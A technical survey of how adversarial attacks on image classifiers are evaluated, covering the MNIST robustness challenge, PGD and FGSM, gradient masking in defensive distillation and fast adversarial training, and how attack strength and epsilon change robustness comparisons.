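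The outer minimum is over the trainer's choice of weights, which aims to reduce the highest loss an attacker can cause, the inner maximum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network like this, so the training procedure approximates it with PGD. For each batch of training images, it picks a random permitted starting point for every image, takes 40 PGD steps of 0.01, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. One starting point per image is enough because the image gets a new one each time it is used.

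The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst perturbation may change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a smooth loss with a single worst perturbation, because the gradient computed with that perturbation held fixed is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since the network's loss has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima, but the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

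The trained weights partly explain how the network resists attack. Its first layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters output zero for every pixel below a threshold, so faint grey smudges on the black background never reach the second layer. Thresholds alone are not enough. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The network also needs enough filters. A version with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second could not learn under PGD training and gave every image the same label.

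### From 364 errors to 1,200

These are the main white-box results. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a clean accuracy of 98.4% for the network. The fooling rates are calculated from that figure, assuming that images the network got wrong before the attack stayed wrong.

| White-box attack | Date | Accuracy | Errors | Fooling rate |
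|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nov 2017 | 96.36% | 364 | 2.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Nov 2017 | 92.52% | 748 | 6.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | Nov 2017 | 89.62% | 1,038 | 8.9% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Aug 2018 | 88.79% | 1,121 | 9.8% |
| Interval attack | Feb 2019 | 88.42% | 1,158 | 10.1% |
| Guided Local Attack (best entry) | Aug 2021 | 88.00% | 1,200 | 10.6% |

The error under attack rises from 3.64% to 12.00%, a factor of 3.3. The fooling rate, which leaves out the roughly 160 clean errors, rises by a factor of about five.

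The best attack found 836 more errors than FGSM. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, ran carefully tuned versions of PGD on the same network, and their results help divide these errors by cause. The counts are net, since a new attack can fail on images that an older one caused the network to misclassify.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy afterwards | Extra errors |
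|---|---|---|
| 100 steps instead of one | 92.52% | 384 |
| 50 starts instead of one | 89.62% | 290 |
| Tuned settings, same amount of computation | 89.03% | 59 |
| 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts | 88.21% | 82 |
| Other search methods (best entry) | 88.00% | 21 |

Adding the random starts before the extra steps hardly changes the breakdown. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) reports an accuracy of 93.48% under FGSM with 50 random starts, and 89.49% under PGD with 200 steps and 50 starts. In this order, the starts account for 288 errors and the steps for 399.

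### What steps and restarts add

PGD improves on FGSM by recomputing the gradient at each step, but with too few steps it can't cross a pixel's permitted range. That range can be 0.6 wide, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4, so a search that starts near one edge can't reach the other.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effects of steps and restarts separately on a network that appears to come from another training run of the same design. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM.

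| | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 steps lowers accuracy by 1.4 points with one start and by 1.1 points with 20. Going from one start to 20 lowers it by 2.8 points at 40 steps and by 2.5 points at 100, but takes 20 times the computation, compared with 2.5 times for the extra steps.

Restarts help because the outcome for an image often depends on where the search begins. If a random start leads to an error with probability $p$, then $r$ independent starts find at least one error with probability

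$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

With $p = 0.05$, a single start usually fails, but at least one of 50 succeeds 92% of the time. With $p = 0.001$, that chance is only 5% for 50 starts and 83% for 1,800. The first restarts therefore succeed mostly on the easier images. The others take far more computation, and restarts never succeed on an image for which $p$ is zero.

The threshold filters may explain why the starting point matters so much on this network. Suppose a filter's threshold is 0.25, a value made up for illustration. The attack is allowed to raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, which would cross the threshold. But the filter's output is flat around 0, so the pixel has no gradient through this filter, and FGSM gets no signal from it to raise the pixel. This is a simple case of gradient masking. A random start lifts some black pixels above 0.25, where the gradient reappears, and each new start lifts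 different ones.

### The choice of loss

The leaderboard lists each of the three standard attacks with two losses, cross-entropy (the usual training loss) and CW (the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true one). Cross-entropy found 4 more errors than CW with FGSM and 52 more with a single run of PGD, but only 9 more with 50 restarts of PGD.

An example from Gowal and colleagues shows how a loss can mislead a search. An image can move only left or right along a line. Moving left can raise one wrong label's score above the true label's within the limit, while moving right brings another wrong label's score closer to the true label's but never above it. The CW loss uses whichever wrong label scores highest, so it rises in both directions. A search that starts in the right half climbs to the right-hand end and fails, so two random starts succeed only 75% of the time. Their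 MultiTargeted attack instead aims at each wrong label in turn and always succeeds in this example. They prove that it finds the worst perturbation whenever the network is linear within the permitted set.

The challenge network is far from linear at this epsilon. With the same number of gradient computations, MultiTargeted reduced its accuracy to 88.43% and ordinary PGD to 88.21%. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted was the stronger attack, leaving 44.05% accuracy against 44.51% for PGD. Gowal and colleagues attribute this reversal to the CIFAR-10 network being nearly linear around each image, whereas the MNIST network has many local peaks, so extra starts help more than a better loss. The best loss can also vary among defended networks, and *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that "no surrogate loss is reliable enough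 on its own". On one such network, PGD with a single loss left accuracy between 60.86% and 62.09%, depending on the loss, while switching between three losses during a run reduced it to 59.97%.

Tuning also suits a lower bound because it can't produce false successes. Gowal and colleagues searched over many settings and kept the most successful, which would bias most measurements upwards, but here every altered image either fools this network or does not.

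### Better starting points and wider searches

Random pixel noise often leaves a network's scores almost unchanged, so fifty random starts can be nearly equivalent. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) draw a random weight for each class and take two steps to maximize the weighted sum of the scores before starting PGD. On a CIFAR-10 network, the scores at different starting points were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for random noise. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) groups this method with targeted restarts because both spread the search over different outputs.

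With equal computation, the new starting points lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on the challenge network. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger on the CIFAR-10 network because it has more non-linear layers. That is hard to reconcile with Gowal and colleagues' finding that the CIFAR-10 network is the more linear of the two around a given image. Epsilon may matter more than depth. It is 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so random starts on MNIST are already spread about ten times as widely. With 1,000 steps and 1,000 starts, Tashiro and colleagues lowered accuracy on the challenge network to 88.13%.

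The Distributionally Adversarial Attack alters a batch of images together. At each step, it combines each image's own gradient with a weighted sum of the gradients of similar images in the batch and a term that pushes the images apart. The other images' gradients may supply a useful direction where an image's own gradient is zero or misleading. Zheng and colleagues found that a single run lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for PGD. With 50 restarts, the accuracies were 88.79% and 89.49%, so most of the single-run advantage came from images that PGD could also fool with more attempts.

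The interval attack computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a small box around the current image, enlarging the box until the bounds no longer rule out an error. It then uses the slope of the bounds to choose the direction of the next step. After several such steps, the attack switches to ordinary PGD to search for an actual error, since the bounds are too loose to locate one.

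The Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, reduced accuracy to 88.25%. It outperformed several gradient attacks on the list, which is further evidence that this network's gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples.

### What the flattening does and does not show

In almost four years after the 50-restart PGD entry, the best accuracy fell by only 1.62 points, or 162 images. The first 120 of these came by February 2019, and the other 42 took another two and a half years. (The leaderboard dates an entry at 88.06% to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist. The year 2020 would fit its place among the other entries.)

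Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD held up fairly well for the total number of errors. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD found 141 of the 162 extra errors, although it needed up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image instead of 5,000. Different attacks also seem to succeed on largely the same images. Gowal and colleagues combined PGD with two attacks based on MultiTargeted, image by image, and found only three more errors than with PGD alone.

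The conjecture fails for some individual images. Wang and colleagues picked two MNIST images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, and ran both attacks from 100,000 random starts. PGD never found an error, and its final losses clustered tightly, the pattern that had led Mądry and colleagues to their conjecture. The interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the starts. With no success in 100,000 attempts, the 95% upper limit on PGD's chance of success per start is about 0.003%, so even with 1,800 starts PGD would find an error on such an image at most about 5% of the time. Because of how the two images were selected, they don't show how common such cases are, but they prove that PGD's losses can cluster tightly even when another attack easily finds adversarial examples.

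A plateau can also result from the limits of the attack method. On several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues found that extra PGD restarts stopped helping, yet MultiTargeted with one restart per target label found more errors than PGD with hundreds of restarts. With PGD alone, the accuracy curve would have flattened well above the accuracy that MultiTargeted could reach.

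The leaderboard curve is also limited as evidence. It could only go down, because new entries normally had to beat all earlier ones to appear, and how fast it fell depended on how many people were still trying. The flattening suggests that another attack of a similar kind would gain little, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the worst-case error, which is at least 12.00%.

### Transfer attacks that beat a white-box attack

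The earlier leaderboard, from when the weights were secret, already contained a warning about FGSM. These entries are set beside two later white-box results.

| Where the attacker computed the images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge network itself | FGSM, CW loss | 96.40% |
| An ordinary network of the same design | FGSM, CW loss | 96.08% |
| A convolutional network of another design | FGSM, CW loss | 94.36% |
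| Three adversarially trained copies | PGD | 93.54% |
| Other networks | AdvGAN | 92.76% |
| The challenge network itself | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |

FGSM images made on the ordinary network with the CW loss caused 392 errors. White-box FGSM caused 364 with cross-entropy and 360 with the CW loss. The fairer comparison uses the same loss for both, and there the transfer attack caused 32 more errors. AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce the perturbations, caused 724 errors, about twice as many as white-box FGSM and nearly as many as a single run of PGD with full access.

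Even a tie between the white-box and transfer attacks would have been suspicious, because access to the weights normally helps the attacker a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained two ordinary networks of this design from different starting weights, FGSM images computed on the first network reduced its accuracy to 3.9% and the second's to 41.9%, a 38-point advantage for the white-box attacker. That advantage had vanished on the challenge network, as it had on Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which again suggests that the white-box attack was weak. By the end of June 2017, transfer results had shown that the challenge network's worst-case error was at least 3.92%, and by late September that it was at least 7.24%. Both figures are above the 3.64% error that white-box FGSM later gave.

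Transfer attacks can also miss adversarial examples, and a stronger attack on the source network isn't always stronger on the target. When the images were computed on an adversarially trained copy, the challenge network was 97.66% accurate against FGSM and 97.79% against PGD. A transfer fooling rate well below the white-box rate would therefore not have shown that the white-box attack was reliable.

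### What the FGSM figure alone would have suggested

A reader who saw only the FGSM result would have concluded that an attacker could cause errors on 3.64% of the test images, most of which the network classifies correctly when not attacked. The true figure is at least 12.00%, or at least 8.36 points higher. Someone planning for failures would have expected 364 errors per 10,000 images and could have faced at least 1,200. The gap is less obvious when the results are given as accuracies, because 96.36% and 88.00% look fairly close.

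A reader who relied on FGSM alone would still have been right that adversarial training had helped enormously, but would have overestimated the improvement about threefold. Under FGSM, an ordinary network of the same design has an error of 96.1%, which is 26 times the challenge network's 3.64%. PGD raises the ordinary network's error to 100%, about eight times the 12.00% that the best challenge entry causes on the challenge network. All these results are for L-infinity attacks, and *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found the same defence highly susceptible to L2 and L0 perturbations.

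Multiplying other FGSM figures by 3.3 would not correct them, because the factor varies between networks. On the ordinary network it is 1.04. The gap between PGD and a stronger attack also varies. Wang and colleagues trained two fully connected MNIST networks against PGD and found that the interval attack raised the success rate from 39.2% to 56.2% on one and from 34.4% to 44.4% on the other. On the challenge network it rose from 7.2% to 11.6%. They reported an average relative gain over PGD of 47%, but for the second network they seem to have divided by the success rate of a CW attack. Dividing by PGD's gives 44%. The challenge network's baseline of 7.2% is also close to the error from a single PGD run. PGD with 50 restarts reaches 10.38%, and using that as the baseline reduces the interval attack's relative gain on that network from 61% to 12%.

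## Networks that resisted the attack they were first tested with

On the MNIST challenge network, FGSM caused fewer than a third of the errors that the best attack did. Other networks looked much safer against the first attack researchers tried but turned out to be much weaker. Defensive distillation reduced one attack's success rate on MNIST from 96% to under 1%, and a network trained on FGSM images labelled 87% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under FGSM. Better attacks then succeeded against both networks on essentially every image. The cause in both cases was gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients no longer help an attack find them.

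### How a gradient can hide an error

Consider a classifier with two classes and an attacker who may change a single pixel by at most 0.1 in either direction. Let $\delta$ be the change and $m(\delta)$ the margin, which is the true class's score minus the other class's score. The network makes an error wherever the margin is negative. The usual training loss and its slope are

$$J(\delta) = \ln\big(1+e^{-m(\delta)}\big), \qquad J'(\delta) = -\frac{m'(\delta)}{1+e^{m(\delta)}}.$$

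Suppose the margin is $2(1-20\delta)$, so errors begin when the pixel rises by 0.05. The loss has a slope of 4.8 at the original image, so FGSM raises the pixel by 0.1 and the attack succeeds.

Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, and errors still begin at 0.05. But the slope at the original image is now about $6 \times 10^{-84}$. Most networks calculate in 32-bit numbers, which cannot hold a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the slope as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and counts as a failure. PGD started from the original image never moves either.

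A slope can also point the wrong way. Let the margin be $1+5\delta$ up to $\delta = 0.02$ and then fall by 20 per unit, so that errors begin at $\delta = 0.075$. At the original image the loss rises to the left, so FGSM moves to $\delta = -0.1$, where the margin is 0.5 and the label is still correct. PGD from the original image ends at the same place, however many steps it takes. From a random starting point, PGD succeeds only if it starts to the right of $\delta = 0.02$, which happens 40% of the time. In a third kind of masking, the slope is correct at the image but changes a short distance away, so FGSM overshoots.

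In all these examples, changes to the input that fool the network still exist. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the masking can often get around it by using a different loss, or by querying the network and estimating from its outputs which direction to change the input.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence that changes only how a network is trained. They tested it on two small networks, each with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Without the defence, clean accuracy was 99.51% on MNIST and 80.95% on CIFAR-10.

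The defence uses the softmax, the formula that converts a network's scores $z_i$ into probabilities, with an added constant $T$ called the temperature:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}.$$

Ordinary networks have a temperature of 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using it.

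Papernot and colleagues expected the graded labels to prevent overconfidence. They also showed that for fixed scores, raising the temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. They suspected that the network would stay insensitive to small pixel changes after the temperature went back to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

They tested the networks with their group's earlier pixel-brightening attack. For each network, they made 900 attempts, trying to get each of 100 images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. Each attempt changed at most 112 pixel values.

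| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The 0.45% success rate on MNIST is 4 successes in 900 attempts. For CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 20, the paper's running text gives 16.76% instead. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The attack could change at most 112 of 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the higher figure may mostly reflect that limit.

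A test with another attack seemed to confirm the result. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, ran FGSM on all 10,000 MNIST test images at an epsilon of 0.3. It succeeded 88.03% of the time on the ordinary network and less than 1.5% on the one distilled at a temperature of 100.

### Scores a hundred times larger

The analysis of the derivatives held the scores fixed, but training changes them. A network whose scores are divided by 100 during training can fit its labels by learning scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and to 482 for a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, scores of this size push one probability to almost exactly 1 and the rest to almost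 exactly 0, and the gradients round to zero as in the one-pixel example. The original paper had already reported that on CIFAR-10, the average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images after distillation, compared with 8 before it.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the pixel attack by dividing the scores by 100 before the softmax and slightly changing the rule for choosing pixels. With the same limit of 112 pixels, the repaired attack reached the chosen label 96.4% of the time on a distilled MNIST network, changing about 36 pixels on average, and 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for the distilled network, and the original attack did better than 86% on ordinary networks, so the difference doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker.

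They then designed an attack that doesn't need the temperature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the perturbation that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is the target label. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the target's score catches up with the highest of the others. A search over $c$ finds a good balance between them. The constant $\kappa$ is normally zero, and a larger value produces errors that the network makes with more confidence. Because the formula uses scores in place of probabilities, it has a useful slope even where the probabilities are flat. In the example with one pixel and enlarged scores, the margin falls by 4,000 per unit everywhere, including at the original image.

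This attack and its versions for the L0 and L-infinity norms succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. They are minimum-norm attacks, so the distances matter more than the 100%. These are the averages for randomly chosen target labels, with pixels on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
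| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%. But the CIFAR-10 L-infinity distance of 0.023 is still only about 6/255, so an attacker who may change each pixel value by 8/255 would still usually succeed.

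The distances also show how far off the FGSM result was. For the easiest target label, the L-infinity distance on the distilled MNIST network averaged 0.14. If more than half of the images had needed a change of over 0.3, the average would have been above 0.15. So at least half of them had an adversarial example within an epsilon of 0.3, where FGSM had succeeded less than 1.5% of the time. (Carlini and Wagner trained their own networks to the published design, so the two figures come from different weights.)

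Rounding to zero does not fully explain these failures. FGSM still fails when the attacker divides the scores by 100 to restore the gradients, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. Their explanation of why the pixel attack fails when it uses scores instead of probabilities also seems incomplete. They attribute the failure to the larger scores, but multiplying every score by the same number would not change which pixels the attack chooses, so distillation must also have changed the scores relative to one another.

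A transfer attack would have exposed the problem without any gradient from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. With $\kappa$ at 40, all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, a $\kappa$ of 20 brought the transfer rate close to 100%. A higher $\kappa$ generally requires a larger change to the image, so these rates don't apply to any particular epsilon. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the defence's inventors, acknowledged that attackers could evade it, discussed its link to gradient masking and proposed a variant.

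### Training on FGSM images

Adversarial training on FGSM images can also mask gradients, because it minimizes the loss on the image that FGSM produces. Training can do this by lowering the loss everywhere within epsilon, or by curving the loss surface so that the loss is low only around the point where FGSM lands.

FGSM training is attractive because it is fast. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against FGSM in about 12 minutes, while training against seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes. They tested the networks using 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The third column gives the typical change to a pixel value in training, calculated from the formula below.

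| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Typical change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The network trained against PGD reached 50.69%. Wong and colleagues called the failure in the first and last rows catastrophic overfitting.

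In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the collapse by measuring a ResNet-18's accuracy on test images throughout its training on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, also at 8/255. At first, FGSM was a fairly good guide, since the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have thought that the network had suddenly become almost immune. But 86.7% is suspicious because it is about as high as the clean accuracy of Wong and colleagues' networks, and an attack that doesn't lower accuracy has probably stopped working.

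These networks are much larger than the digit classifiers, but the same collapse can happen in small networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that even one filter can make the loss strongly non-linear around an image.

### What causes the collapse

Wong and colleagues suggested that the network overfits to a narrow set of perturbations. When FGSM starts from the original image, it moves each pixel value up or down by exactly epsilon, and a random start makes the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training against a ten-step PGD whose final perturbations they also forced to plus or minus epsilon. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so robustness does not depend on this variety.

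They argue instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. Some pixels start near one end of their range and finish in the middle. With $d$ pixel values, a step size $\alpha$ and a random start, the expected L2 size of the perturbation is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}},$$

and for inputs as large as images it is close to this limit. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the typical change per pixel value in the table. The formula also accounts for the last row. A step of twice epsilon carries every pixel to the edge of its range wherever it starts, so the random start no longer reduces the perturbation, and training collapses as it does without one.

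A smaller perturbation helps because FGSM relies on a linear approximation, which is more accurate over short distances. If this is right, a shorter FGSM step without randomness should work equally well, and it did. With training stopped before any collapse, a plain step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how linear the loss is by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within epsilon of it. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. The cosine dropped sharply at the moment of collapse.

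Researchers still disagree about why training collapses in this way. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the FGSM step, which is supposed to raise the loss, already lowers it on a few training images before the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network has learned to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. On this account, the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were such a trigger. This is plausible because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes another cause, a drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss.

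### Remedies and their limits

Stopping training before the collapse is the simplest remedy, but it leaves the network undertrained. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, it gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD and reduced clean accuracy to 71.14%. A random start works only for small perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended successful training from an epsilon of 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. At 16/255, a random start with early stopping gave 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for training against PGD. The drawback of a shorter step is that the network never trains on full-size perturbations.

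The paper's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at the image and at the random point have different directions. It prevented the collapse at larger epsilons too and came close to the robustness of PGD training, but roughly tripled the training time.

*SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, sorts most later remedies into added randomness, penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. One remedy, proposed in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), replaces the sign step, which changes every pixel by the same amount, with a step that changes pixels with larger gradients more. Combined with random noise and a penalty, it reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and required 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training.

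The same paper describes a control that used an ordinary FGSM step in this recipe, and training collapsed on one of three seeds. A report based on a single seed could easily have missed the problem. Even three seeds may be too few, since a recipe that collapses on a third of all seeds would show no collapse in three runs about 30% of the time.

### Why the test needs a different attack

Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is the strongest known for the threat model. Training has changed the network to make that attack fail, so a different attack may now be stronger against it. This problem is much less common with PGD training than with FGSM training, but it still occurs. The recipe that reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack reached 56.12% under 50 steps of PGD, and other attacks found errors that PGD had missed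 on the MNIST challenge network.

The same caution applies to an attack that guided the design of a defence. Papernot and colleagues designed distillation to shrink the gradients that their attack relied on, although they never trained on adversarial images. Using PGD to decide when to stop FGSM training also makes PGD part of the defence's design.

Adding attacks helps only if they would fail for different reasons. On distilled networks, a saturated softmax stopped FGSM, DeepFool, the older optimisation attack L-BFGS, and Papernot and colleagues' version of the pixel attack, which used the probabilities instead of the scores. Counting an image as fooled if any of the four succeeded would hardly have changed the result. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues see little use in combining attacks as similar as PGD and the basic iterative method.

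### Four checks on an attack

Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking whether the attack has certain properties that a perfect attack would have. An attack that lacks any of them must have missed some adversarial examples.

More steps should make an attack stronger, so PGD should succeed at least as often as FGSM, and the evaluator should keep adding steps until doubling their number no longer raises the success rate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge in under 1,000 steps, although some cases have required a million. On the collapsed ResNet-18, this check immediately shows that FGSM is too weak, because PGD lowers accuracy from 86.7% to zero. But the check can miss a flat loss. If the gradient is exactly zero, the image is unchanged after both 100 and 200 steps, so the attack appears to have converged.

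A larger epsilon should raise the success rate, and an epsilon large enough to turn any image grey should reduce accuracy to chance, which is 10%. FGSM would probably have failed this check on a distilled network. It changes nothing where the gradient is zero, whatever the epsilon, so accuracy would have stayed far above chance. Papernot and McDaniel reported FGSM results only for an epsilon of 0.3.

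Attacks that don't use gradients should not do better than those that do. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing them image by image, since even a few images that only the gradient-free attack can fool suggest gradient masking. The choice of gradient-free attack matters because some estimate the slope from small changes in the output probabilities, which a distilled network often rounds to exactly 0 and 1. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, so scaling up all the scores by the same factor doesn't affect it. It moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Such attacks can take more than 100,000 queries per image, so an evaluator may have to run them on a sample. They also tend to fail on networks that make random choices when classifying.

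Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a sound evaluation. Some of the strongest known defences don't meet every item, and a useless defence could probably meet them all. Distillation would have passed one of their other checks, which is to weaken the defence and confirm that the attack then succeeds. At a temperature of 1 the pixel attack succeeded 91% of the time, and its success rate fell almost steadily as the temperature rose. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their L2 attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example, so the pixel attack's results were not good evidence that a higher temperature made the network safer.

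Extra steps and restarts can also stop helping while errors remain to be found. PGD failed from 100,000 random starts on Wang and colleagues' two MNIST images, although another attack succeeded easily. PGD's results on those images would have passed any test for convergence. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to work out why an attack fails and then design one that avoids the cause, as Carlini and Wagner did when they replaced the probabilities with the scores.

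## How epsilon and norm change the comparison of models

Every attack on the MNIST challenge network had to stay within an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3. This shared limit made the attacks comparable, but the results don't show how the network would rank against others at 0.2 or 0.4, or under a limit in another norm. Two networks can switch rank when epsilon or the norm changes, even if the attack finds every adversarial example.

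### Curves that cross

Suppose two networks both label the same five images correctly. The smallest perturbations that fool network A have sizes 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. For network B, the sizes are 0.02, 0.04, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. A perfect attack would leave these accuracies:

| Epsilon | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
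| Network B | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Which network is safer depends on how much the attacker can change each image. At an epsilon of 0.10, network A looks far better than network B. At 0.20, A misclassifies all five images, while B still gets three right.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed comparing whole curves of this kind instead of single points. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) then proved that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of epsilons with no value in common, the paper constructs a data set and two classifiers so that one classifier has the lower error at every epsilon on the first list and the other has the lower error at every epsilon on the second. The classifiers split a line at different points, and as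 epsilon grows, the attacker reaches new data points alternately for one classifier and the other. So testing at a handful of epsilons can't rule out reversals between them.

They also found crossings in real networks, using small CIFAR-10 classifiers with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters) and two fully connected ones. The networks differ only in how other researchers had trained them. Margin training adds a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. These are the errors under PGD in the L-infinity norm:

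| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Adversarial, with margin penalty | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin penalty in two norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Of the four robust training methods, adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. Its last place is uncertain, because sampling error could explain the difference between 91% and 92%, which are rounded figures. The reversal between adversarial training and the provable bound is much clearer. The error of adversarial training is 5 points lower at 1/255 and 11 points higher at 4/255, and on 10,000 images a difference of about 1.4 points is enough to rule out chance.

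Risse and colleagues ran PGD with a library's default settings, so each error they report is a lower bound on the network's worst-case error. A stronger attack could shift the point where two networks' error curves cross, or remove the crossing by raising one network's error more than the other's.

### Full curves for sixteen defences

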